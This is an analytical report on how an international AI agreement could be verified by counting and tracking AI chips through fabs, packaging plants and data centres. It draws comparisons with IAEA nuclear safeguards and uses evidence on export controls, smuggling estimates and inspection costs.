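Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations and six include tracking of chip production, but only three include inspections inside fabs. If a register relied on manufacturers' own figures, nobody could tell whether it was complete, which is the weakness Shavit set out to avoid.

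The plans broadly agree on tracking chips, but they are also not fully independent of one another. MIRI staff wrote the draft agreement, Barnett's paper, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Koopmanschap and Barten based their framework partly on the draft agreement, and Shavit and Baker built on each other's work.

### Smaller hoards are harder to find

Inspectors who miss some chips at the factory might still find the data centre that uses them, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises against relying on this. Developers are getting better at distributed training, in which many separate sites work on one model, so a developer breaking an agreement might not need a large building. According to the paper, following chips through their narrow supply chain would probably reveal more.

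Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of an agreement into preventing the misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips under control, and finding hidden ones. They think finding hidden chips will be the first of these tasks to become impractical as smaller numbers of chips begin to matter. They also expect hidden data centres to become a problem before secret fabs do.

Their argument depends mostly on cooling. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. It needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size, and satellites can usually pick it out. With 1,000 H100s, ordinary chillers like those on a hospital are enough. With 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container. An owner trying to hide might conceal far more, and the analysis could not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000. They acknowledge that the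 10,000 figure comes from a single study of public images and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect production tracking to hold up better, because inspectors follow each chip from the fab and the method does not depend on the size of the eventual data centre. If a fab could not be tracked, governments would halt its production. But tracking would become more expensive, because detecting that 100 chips are missing takes a hundred times as many checks as detecting that 10,000 are, as the table of random checks shows. They also accept that stealing enough chips in transit would get easier.

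They assume that governments carry out these measures successfully, and leave out legal and commercial objections. They also don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. This is a large omission because international inspectors would mostly be needed where governments don't trust each other's figures.

### What could start now

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors could start with simple methods, such as visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras, as soon as governments let them in. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers could also start early and cover chip production. Most of the other methods it reviews need years of research. More access can often make up for missing technology, but the paper assumes that governments badly want an agreement to work.

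*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to assess a country's nuclear programme. Krawec considers how technically difficult each counterpart would be, whether it would need several governments, who would want it and how soon it could start. She discusses three in detail.

| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility |
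|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Shared database of news, research, company announcements and hardware shipments | High |
| Voluntary reporting by states | Developers publish more about their models, audits and use of computing power | Medium |
| Itemised list of the nuclear material at a plant | Confidential list of the chips, memory and other hardware at a data centre | Low |

The hardware inventory is the closest to nuclear accounting. Krawec considers the idea sound, but it got the lowest rating because no international body exists that could demand or check such lists. Her example covers data centres, but an inventory of the dies and finished chips at a packaging plant would face the same obstacle. The rating is therefore weak evidence of whether counting chips would work once such a body existed.

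The public database scored well because researchers could set it up without anyone's permission. It would probably be useful for spotting new plants and large shipments, but less useful for counting chips, as the wide range of outside estimates for Huawei suggests.

As of December 2026, no international agreement in force covers AI chip production, and no inspectorate has the right to count chips at a fab or packaging plant. The nearest existing measures are national export controls. Avellar and Grunewald report that foreign data centres with one type of advance American approval must keep inventory logs and send reports twice a year. The American rule of November 2026 requires fabs to check who is behind certain orders. Both measures govern who gets chips, but they don't produce a verified count of the chips made worldwide or give other governments access to the plants.

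The American agency in charge, the Bureau of Industry and Security, also has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in the 2027 financial year, which Avellar and Grunewald think would only partly close the gap. They propose that accredited private auditors do some of the work, and that governments use export controls to test methods for a later international agreement.

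Baker makes a similar case for starting small. Nuclear inspections covered research reactors before a country's whole nuclear industry, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's medium-range missiles before their long-range ones. But the parties had agreed to those inspections, and China might not trust methods that the United States had developed to keep chips away from Chinese companies.

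### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

Many people have suggested an international agency for AI modelled on the IAEA, and many others have dismissed it. Krawec, who takes no side, cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz on the view that the model is unworkable. She finds that critics usually object that the technologies differ, that nobody could enforce the rules, or that states play a different role in AI. She replies that these objections concern the agency as a whole and have little bearing on whether a particular tool, such as an inventory, would transfer to AI.

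Brundage, who supports the idea, says such an agency would need access to the computing supply chain and the largest data centres, and a reputation for neutrality. The idea's most serious weakness is probably what he calls the "last mile" problem. Inspectors in Iran could measure uranium enrichment, but the United States and Israel still seemed to disagree about whether Iran had decided to build a bomb. Likewise, an AI agency might know where every chip was but not notice when a company switched off an important safety feature. Shavit's system has a related gap, because people can copy a forbidden model after it has been trained without leaving any trace in the chip records.

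Supporters can reply that counting chips is only meant to make other checks possible. Shavit and MIRI both combine it with monitoring of what the chips do, and that monitoring is worth little if a company also has chips that nobody knows about. This reply seems good for large training runs but is much weaker for dangerous work that needs few chips. Brundage himself expects that tracking the ten largest data centres would be far easier than tracking the top thousand.

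The objection about enforcement is harder to answer. Brundage accepts that an agency could not make a determined government obey, and that its rules might cover only the most obvious dangers. He still thinks the agency would be useful, because companies and countries that knew their rivals were following basic safety rules would feel less pressure to neglect safety. Barnett adds that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections even though they deeply distrusted each other.

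Both of those governments had already decided they wanted limits on missiles. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they list reasons it might not appear: the United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections could leak secrets, and industry would lose money. The published plans make a reasonable case that willing governments could count most new AI chips, but they offer much less evidence that governments will become willing.

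### Comparing the three stages

If governments did become willing, they would have to decide where to send most of their inspectors. The table applies the six questions to the three candidate stages.

| | Wafer fabrication | High-bandwidth memory | Packaging and final testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must every AI chip pass through it? | Yes | No, some chips use other memory | Yes, but some need only ordinary packaging |
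| How few sites are there? | A handful of leading complexes, plus fabs at older nodes | Three main companies, with Chinese firms starting up | Concentrated in Taiwan, but spreading fast |
| Can the output be counted? | Wafers yes, working dies only by checking the rejects | Yes, once the stacks are finished | Yes, if inspectors also see the parts and rejects |
| How close is it to a usable chip? | About 16 weeks | About two months | Finished |
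| How hard is it to copy in secret? | Very hard | Hard | Easier than the others |
| Can controlled products be told from exempt ones? | Partly, by die size and masks | Usually, except for custom designs | Often by sight, otherwise by testing |

Inspectors would do best to monitor both wafer fabrication and packaging. Every AI chip needs a logic die, and a secret fab is very hard to build, but a fab's records don't reliably show how many working chips will come out. A packaging plant's records do, but a secret packaging plant is easier to build than a secret fab. With inspectors at both, any good die that leaves a fab and doesn't arrive at a declared packaging plant counts as missing. Under such a system, some packaging plant would have had to report receiving the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo.

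High-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be a useful third check on the leading chips, particularly where the memory stacks come from another company in another country. It is a poor substitute for either of the other two stages, because designers can leave it out of their chips.

Chip inspectors would also have an advantage over nuclear inspectors, because an AI chip has to go through both a fab and a packaging plant. A state can get material for a bomb through either enrichment or reprocessing, so it can choose whichever it finds easier to hide. Anyone cheating on chip production would have to deceive the inspectors at one plant and avoid or deceive them at the other. This protection is weakest in a country that has both kinds of plant, as China does, because one government could arrange for the two sets of records to match. Inspectors there would need to count the dies themselves at both plants.

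## Chips stay in use for years

A count at a packaging plant shows how many AI chips exist on the day they leave, but the chips can then run for years, and their owners can move, resell or repurpose them. This limits what the count can establish. Nuclear material mostly doesn't get used up either, so the durability of chips is a weaker objection to the nuclear comparison than it may seem.

### When nuclear safeguards end

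Under paragraph 11 of the 1972 model agreement, safeguards on nuclear material end when the IAEA determines that the material has been consumed in a reactor, has been diluted too far for any relevant nuclear use, or can't practicably be recovered. The agency ends safeguards on exported material only when the receiving state has taken responsibility for it. If material in waste seems impractical to recover for now, the state can't simply write it off and has to consult the agency about what to do.

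Reactors consume only part of their fuel. By the Karlsruhe figures, a tonne of spent fuel contains about 10 kg of plutonium, which is more than a significant quantity, so safeguards continue after the fuel leaves the reactor. Separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium last far longer than any chip. Half of a quantity of plutonium-239 decays in about 24,000 years, and half of a quantity of uranium-235 in about 700 million years.

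Nuclear inspectors are therefore used to tracking things that last for years. The bigger difference is that they can seal a container of plutonium and leave it in storage, whereas a chip earns money only while it runs, and technicians need to open servers for repairs. A missing chip, like a missing centrifuge, can also keep working for whoever has it.

A chip agreement would need its own rule for when a chip can be removed from the register. Destroyed chips could clearly come off, but old chips are a harder case. Nvidia's A100 came out in 2020, and by the conversion in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), three of them still have about the computing power of one H100. CNAS expects that developers will need less and less hardware to build a model with a given dangerous ability. So an old chip can become more useful for making something the agreement forbids, even as it falls behind the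 newest chips. Negotiators couldn't safely remove chips from the register just because they were out of date.

### A balance for the world's chips

The number of usable chips changes from year to year like this:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + P_t - F_t - R_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the stock at the end of year $t$, $P_t$ is production during the year, $F_t$ is the number of chips that fail, and $R_t$ is the number that owners retire. Inspectors should be wary of $R_t$ because owners often retire a working chip when a newer one does more computation with the same electricity, and someone else may want to buy the old one. Inspectors should keep a retired chip in the stock unless someone destroys it.

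Since chips differ so much, analysts usually measure the stock in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of an H100. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running, assuming a chip takes three months to go from sale into operation.

Epoch AI also estimates that the total grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022. Growth has probably slowed a little, because Epoch AI reports that the computing power sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. If the total did grow 3.3-fold in 2025, about 14 million of the 20 million were sold that year. Sales 2.5 times as large in 2026 would add another 35 million, for a total of roughly 55 million. This is only an extrapolation, but it shows that most of the stock is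 new.

Because most of the stock is less than two years old, analysts can estimate today's total without knowing exactly how long chips last. Epoch AI's database *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract retired chips. According to its notes, AI hardware generally lasts several years, the exact figure is controversial, and many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. Ignoring retirements makes little difference now, but it would make a large difference if production slowed down.

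### Why a halt makes old chips matter more

Suppose monitoring starts when the world has 20 million H100-equivalents. If the total then doubles every year and owners retire nothing, it reaches 160 million after three years, and the chips that predate monitoring make up one eighth of it. More generally, if the total grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the old share after $t$ years is

$$\frac{1}{g^{\,t}}$$

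The share stops falling when production stops.

| What happens after monitoring starts | Old share after 1 year | Old share after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Total doubles every year | 50% | 12.5% |
| Total grows 2.5-fold every year | 40% | 6.4% |
| Total doubles for one year, then production stops | 50% | 50% |
| Production stops at once | 100% | 100% |

The old chips would take a long time to wear out. Suppose the total number of chips had been doubling every year before production halted, and each chip lasts exactly six years. Three years into the halt, 89% of the chips would still work, because so many were new when production stopped. If each chip lasted four years, 53% would still work. Owners would probably also take better care of their chips if they couldn't replace them.

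This complicates plans that treat a halt as the last resort, including the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. A halt would prevent new chips from going uncounted, but inspectors would then depend entirely on having found the old ones.

Even when production continues, hidden chips can become a small share of the world's total and still provide a lot of computing power. If owners hid 5% of the original 20 million, they would have one million H100-equivalents. If the world's total then doubled every year for three years, the hidden chips would make up only 0.6% of it, but they would still be 62,500 times the 16-H100 limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Growth in the monitored stock therefore helps stop a cheat from matching the leading developers, but it doesn't help stop anyone from doing a fixed amount of computing.

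H100-equivalents may also overstate how much old chips can do. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Chips from a year earlier would therefore make up 22% of the capacity to run agents, but 38% of the 8-bit computing power. A treaty that measured only arithmetic speed would not account for this difference.

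### Chips that disappeared after sale

Export controls provide the best evidence of how quickly sellers lose track of chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At 660,000, smuggled chips would be about 3% of the world's total and roughly a third of China's.

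The estimate combines two methods. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The analysts then adjust for false or exaggerated allegations and for undiscovered cases. They assume that about a quarter of diversion comes to light, partly because research on tax evasion and corporate fraud suggests detection rates of 25% and 33%, but they accept that the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

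The second method estimates sales of these chips within China, where the trade is legal. It multiplies the number of dealers in 2024, estimated at 38 to 150, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be from about 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers.

| Estimate | Period | Middle figure, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion cases | To end of 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
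| Resale market | To end of 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Both combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Earlier estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

The combined range is narrower partly because the analysts averaged the two sets of simulations, so it probably understates the uncertainty. ChinaTalk's figure is weak confirmation because it builds on a 2024 CNAS estimate whose method also influenced the resale calculation.

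The largest prosecution is the Super Micro case. The US Justice Department alleges that the defendants sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed them on towards China. The indictment puts a figure on the servers that reached China only for April and May 2025, when $510 million worth allegedly arrived. But it also alleges that most of the servers the company ordered for the defendants were diverted there. Most of the allegations in the database have not been proved in court.

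Another case, that of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, resembles a nuclear material balance. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but when Nvidia took stock of the company's sites, it found servers equivalent to about 86,000. It isn't clear from these figures whether the other 50,000 or so went to China, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none did. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit trade, reports that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

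Customs records allow another check, similar to comparing what one nuclear plant shipped with what the next received. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI says the gap is consistent with smuggling, though customs offices can also classify or value the same goods differently. C4ADS identified a much smaller amount, about $13.4 million, in 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia whose records named restricted chips. It says this total almost certainly understates the problem.

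These figures cover chips that the seller's government has lost track of, which a country wouldn't necessarily hide from international inspectors. If China joined an agreement, it could declare smuggled chips along with all the others. But a register that listed only each chip's first buyer would have been wrong about hundreds of thousands of chips within a few years.

### Asking a chip where it is

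Visiting the buyer isn't enough if the buyer can move the chips afterwards. CNAS describes a smuggler who ordered 2,400 chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre for inspectors to see, and then shipped them to China.

Trusted servers could use the reply-time check that Avellar and Grunewald describe to test a chip's distance as often as necessary. The owner can slow the replies to make the chip seem farther away but can't speed them up. To make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia, someone would have to extract the chip's secret key and put the key in a device in Malaysia.

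Kellerman's 2025 essay *This Chip will Self-Destruct* reports that a start-up located an Nvidia H100 to within 500 km by exchanging messages with Google data centres. The start-up used only existing products, so the method might work on some chips already sold. That accuracy is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Hanoi from Nanning, a Chinese city across the border. An inspector also could not use it to work out which building to visit.

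Owners can also disconnect a chip from the internet or run it on a private network. A chip that stops replying may be broken, in storage or stolen, so someone has to check in person. The method would therefore be more useful for deciding where to send inspectors than for replacing them.

American lawmakers have tried to make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips and oblige exporters to report any found in the wrong place or with an unexpected user. The Commerce Department could keep a record of each chip's location and current user. That record would be close to a chip register, but it would cover only exports under American control. In September 2026, C4ADS was still calling for meaningful checks on users after sale, which suggests they were not yet routine.

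Kellerman objects that this would give the United States great power over computers in other countries, especially if it could also switch chips off. He expects rival governments to resist the necessary servers and China to keep developing its own chips. An international agreement would at least need servers that no single government controlled.

CNAS also describes "offline licensing", in which each chip would need a licence for a fixed amount of computing and would slow down or stop once it had done that much. The chip would still last for years, but its licence would run out, like fuel. A stolen chip could do only the work left on its last licence. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a design based on firmware, the chip's built-in control software, so some existing chips might be able to get the feature through an update. Like the chips' other security features, though, it might not withstand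 tampering by a government that physically has the chip.

### From the first inventory to the shredder

Inspectors would first need an inventory of existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. By another estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Two governments and five companies could therefore declare most of the world's AI computing power.

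Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, since the total almost matches the one above. Of the other 4.5 million, they attribute 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners. They guess that more work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which would be a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

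The limit is unreliable because an error of only 5% in the total would add or remove another million. Inspectors can count finished chips exactly, but if they arrive years after the sale they have to rely on estimates, as they do for plutonium in pipes. Manufacturers' sales records would help a great deal. The declaration would also have to cover chips in warehouses or on the way to a data centre, which came to about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

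Knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell you where it is either. A catalogue of the largest data centres accounts for only 15% of the 20.2 million. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments track all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement starts. This assumes that no registered chip later goes missing unnoticed. A register entry is only as reliable as the last check on the chip, and the 2,400 chips in Malaysia would have passed their last check.

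Random checks at data centres would keep the register up to date, but the work involved would depend on the size of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s each. There could be 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100. Inspectors could stay permanently at many of the large sites. Visiting 25,000 small sites once a year would take 100 teams, each checking one site every working day, and would still miss any chips in buildings not identified as data centres.

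Confirming that a chip is where it should be doesn't show how it has been used. *Article VII* of the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website therefore provides for continuous checks on how chips are used. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they still couldn't tell what a group of chips was being used for, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off.

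Scher and colleagues would count a broken chip as working until inspectors had overseen its destruction, but inspectors would also have to confirm that it was the right chip. A dead chip can't prove its identity with its secret key, as a working one can, so an owner could hand over a dummy with the right label and keep the real chip. If a country with a million chips reported that 5% had failed in a year when only 4% had, the false claims would cover 10,000 working chips.

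Inspectors could guard against this by opening a sample of the dead chips, as they would with a packaging plant's rejects. But for chips made before monitoring began, they may have no record of the parts inside to check the sample against.

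## Civilian uses, trade secrets and changing products

Even a complete chip register would not show what anyone was doing with the chips. Most chips are used for ordinary commercial work, and their makers keep their methods secret and replace their products every year or two. Each of these facts is a reason to doubt that nuclear safeguards methods would work for chips.

### The same chip can do permitted and forbidden work

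Nuclear technology has civilian uses too, but inspectors can learn a lot about uranium's likely purpose by measuring its enrichment. Uranium enriched to 4% suits a power reactor and can't make a bomb, while enrichment to 90% raises suspicion of a weapons programme. Inspectors can't make a similar measurement on an AI chip, because a company can use an H100 to analyse medical scans in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon without physically changing it. Baker notes that nuclear inspectors have never had to detect a violation from limited access to software, computer hardware or AI models, so there is no nuclear method to copy.

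Production monitoring can establish how many chips exist, how fast they are and who first received them. Inspectors can use those figures to calculate the most computing that a country or company could have done. If that maximum is too low for a large training run, they can rule one out; otherwise, they need other evidence to tell whether one took place.

Counting chips works better for monitoring the training of models than their use. According to Barnett, a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The weights of the top openly available models take up about a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold such a model, fewer than the 16 that Scher and colleagues would let people keep unmonitored. Counting chips would therefore do little to stop someone using a dangerous model that already existed. Barnett thinks preventing the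 training of such models would cost governments far less than containing them afterwards.

The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include four main ways to check how chips are used. Authorities can monitor the work as it happens, audit the records of a training run afterwards, build limits into the hardware, or require approval in advance. Barnett thinks such checks would ideally distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) while revealing little else. If governments didn't trust the checks, they could show each other everything their chips were running, or switch the chips off and let the other side's inspectors confirm it. Full disclosure would reveal trade secrets, and a shutdown would stop civilian work as well as forbidden work.

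Military chips raise a further difficulty. Under paragraph 14 of the IAEA's 1972 model agreement, a state can withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for military activities other than making explosives. The usual example is submarine reactors. The state must promise not to use the material in weapons and must keep the agency informed of the total amount. The agency does not approve the activity or learn its classified details, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

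Barnett thinks some governments may want to keep their military data centres out of chip tracking. If negotiators copied paragraph 14, a government could put 50,000 chips in a military data centre, report the number and refuse all checks on their use. This would be a wider loophole than the nuclear one, because someone has to remove and process submarine fuel before it can be used in a bomb, while the government could start a forbidden training run on the chips the same day.

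### Chips redesigned to fit under a limit

An agreement also has to define which chips it covers. American export rules do this mainly by performance, using a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$$

An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000.

The first version of the rule, in October 2022, covered chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a data rate to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with versions of its A100 and H100 that computed just as fast but had slower links, so Chinese companies could buy them without a licence. The figures below are rounded from Nvidia's specifications.

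| Chip | TPP | Data rate to other chips | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 GB/s | 2 TB/s |
| A800, for China | 5,000 | 400 GB/s | 2 TB/s |
| H100 | 16,000 | 900 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H800, for China | 16,000 | 400 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H20, for China | 2,400 | 900 GB/s | 4 TB/s |
| H200 | 16,000 | 900 GB/s | 4.8 TB/s |

The chips could still be used for training despite their slower links. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

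The American government rewrote the definition in October 2023 and dropped the data-rate test, according to the National Law Review (2023). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) cited press reports that updates would follow at least once a year. Nvidia then released the H20, which has faster memory than the H100 but only about a seventh of its computing speed, keeping it just under the new limits. It is therefore poor at training models from scratch but good at generating text.

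The US government told Nvidia in April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence too, then said in July that it would grant licences. On 8 December, President Trump announced that China could buy the much faster H200 in exchange for a 25% fee to the government (JD Supra, 2026). Under the resulting rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The bureau seems to have set these limits to fit two products already on sale, although it also added a limit on memory bandwidth, the property that the H20 had kept.

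Nuclear rules produce the same behaviour. Research-reactor fuel at 19.75% enrichment sits just below the 20% line for highly enriched uranium, even though 91% of the enrichment work for a bomb is already done. Safeguards cope with this because inspectors also count material below the line, and because the formula for effective kilograms rises gradually with enrichment. A chip agreement could likewise count a slower chip as a fraction of an H100 instead of exempting it. To allow for designs like the H20, it could use whichever of two ratios is larger:

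$$\text{weight} = \max\left(\frac{\text{TPP}}{16{,}000},\ \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{3.35\ \text{TB/s}}\right)$$

An H20 would count as 0.15 of an H100 by computing speed but 1.2 by memory bandwidth, so its weight would be 1.2, the higher figure. Makers would probably look for a third property to exploit, but they would gain less from each redesign. Inspectors could measure both properties at final testing. The January 2026 rule already requires independent laboratories in the United States to test chips before export, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

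A limit on chips doesn't cover customers who rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November 2026 rule as a way to stop buyers from avoiding the restrictions by renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

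The limit applies to a single data centre or several linked ones. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves these customers. Operators may therefore start arranging data centres to fit under a limit, as Nvidia did when designing chips.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their owner starts using them to serve restricted customers. Nobody could detect this change by inspecting the chips, so exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops use to suggest products. To know whether this exemption applied, regulators would have to rely on the data centre's account of what its customers were doing.

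### Can computing power have a significant quantity?

A significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg because that is roughly what a bomb needs. For computing power, the nearest equivalent is the amount of arithmetic needed to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows this amount, so they suggest low limits. Their draft would ban training runs of more than $10^{24}$ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$.

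Since inspectors count chips and not operations, they would need to know how quickly missing chips could reach the limit:

$$\text{time} = \frac{\text{operations needed}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{operations per second for each}}$$

An H100 running at half its peak 8-bit speed does about $10^{15}$ operations a second. The last column of the table assumes that better training methods achieve the same result with one ninth of the operations.

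| Missing H100s | Time to do $10^{24}$ operations | Time for the same result two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 80 days |
| 100 | 116 days | 13 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 31 hours |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 hours |

The ninefold cut comes from the low end of the estimates that Barnett cites. In those estimates, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor $g$ of between 3 and 60 each year. After $t$ years, the amount needed is

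$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{g^{\,t}}$$

so threefold gains leave one ninth after two years, and sixtyfold gains leave one part in 3,600.

DeepSeek's R1 model took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, by the figures in Scher and colleagues' paper, which is four times the paper's limit. If training efficiency tripled each year, a developer could match R1 within the limit after about 15 months. If it rose sixtyfold each year, a developer could do so after about four months. The limit of 16 H100s would weaken at the same rate. To keep the same protection with efficiency tripling each year, governments would have to lower that limit to fewer than two chips after two years and to about one after two and a half.

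The nuclear figures are also open to dispute, but they don't go out of date like this. Cochran argued that the significant quantity for plutonium was about eight times too large. With threefold gains each year, a limit on computing would be nine times too large after two years, even if negotiators had chosen it perfectly.

The estimates range from 3 to 60, which is too wide for a precise rule, and progress might slow under an agreement. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into more efficient training partly for this reason. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. An agreement could still define a "significant quantity" of computing power for planning inspections, as the IAEA does with its 8 kg figure, but would have to revise it regularly.

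### What inspectors would learn, and what they would cost

To draw up accounts for a fab, inspectors would need its owner to disclose how many wafers it started, how many dies failed, which masks it used and which customers it supplied. Some of these numbers are trade secrets. A rival who knew the yield could estimate the fab's costs, and one who knew how many wafers carried a new design could guess the customer's sales plans.

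Owners of enrichment plants could keep their main secrets inside the centrifuges, but a fab's accounts would reveal its yield, which is a trade secret. Even the special accounting area that the 1972 model allows around a sensitive process step would protect only the manufacturing recipe.

Other protections in the IAEA's model might help more. Only agency staff who need the information for their work may see it. The agency may publish summaries of the material it safeguards only if the states concerned agree. Particularly sensitive design documents can stay on the state's premises. State officials may accompany inspectors, who may not operate the plant themselves. A chip agreement could adopt all of these protections, although companies would still have to trust the inspectorate not to leak information.

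Under the model, a member state and the agency also each pay their own costs, but the agency reimburses extraordinary expenses that result from its specific requests if it agreed to do so in advance. Stopping a fab would be an extraordinary expense. At TSMC's 2026 capacity, losing one day of 3 nm production would mean about 5,500 fewer wafers. If each wafer carried 60 dies and 70% of them worked, that would be enough for about 115,000 two-die chips.

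According to IAEA publications that Baker cites, checking the whole inventory of a large nuclear plant can take up to ten inspectors one or two weeks and tends to involve a shutdown. An annual shutdown of that length would be very expensive at a leading fab, so inspectors would have to take inventory while production continued.

Baker's rough estimates of inspection costs cover data centres but not factories, because he assumed that production could be checked without interrupting it. He defined a serious violation as using 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. To be cautious, he assumed a world stock of 2.5 billion chips, far more than exist. Inspectors would then need 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year for a 90% chance of detection. He estimated that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year and checks another 25,000 seals, so he judged the two workloads broadly comparable.

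He also estimated that nuclear inspections cost the world economy about 0.002% of its output if plants lose two days a year to them. For AI chip checks he estimated 0.006%, assuming that each check takes 100 chips out of use for a day and, very conservatively, that AI chips produce all of the world's output.

Baker's figures now need two changes. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million chips, fewer than Baker assumed, which makes any given number of missing chips easier to find. But the limits under discussion are much lower than 10,000 chips, which makes violations harder to detect. The table repeats his calculation with the smaller stock, treating each of the 20.2 million as one chip.

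| Missing chips that inspectors must detect | Checks a year | Computing lost to checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,650 | 0.006% |
| 1,000 | 46,500 | 0.06% |
| 100 | 465,000 | 0.6% |
| 16 | 2.9 million | 4% |

Inspectors would have far less work than the IAEA if they only had to detect 10,000 missing chips, but detecting 16 would take about 18 times as many checks. These figures are based on one round of checks a year, while 1,000 missing H100s could reach Scher and colleagues' limit in 12 days. Monthly rounds would require 12 times as many checks.

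Baker compared the site visits needed for 100 to 1,000 large data centres with the IAEA's inspections, which number about 2,900 a year. The comparison still holds with the more recent estimate of 335 to 1,325 sites above 10 megawatts, since inspecting each twice a year would take at most 2,650 visits. But inspecting all 10,000 to 30,000 sites above 0.1 megawatts even once a year would take several times as many visits as the IAEA makes.

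Staff for the factories would be affordable by comparison. A packaging plant with four inspection posts, each occupied by one person around the clock, would need

$$4 \times 3 \times 365 = 4{,}380\ \text{man-days a year},$$

or about 15 inspectors. Twenty such plants would need fewer than 300. The larger commercial risks are a leak or a stopped production line.

### The shortage keeps moving

A shortage at one stage of production makes that stage attractive to monitor, because nobody can easily bypass it. But the stage with the tightest supply has changed several times since 2023.

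In 2023, packaging limited the supply of Nvidia's chips because TSMC didn't have enough CoWoS capacity to meet demand. That capacity may have grown about ninefold by the end of 2026, and TrendForce has relayed a report that the gap between supply and demand is narrowing from 20% to 10%.

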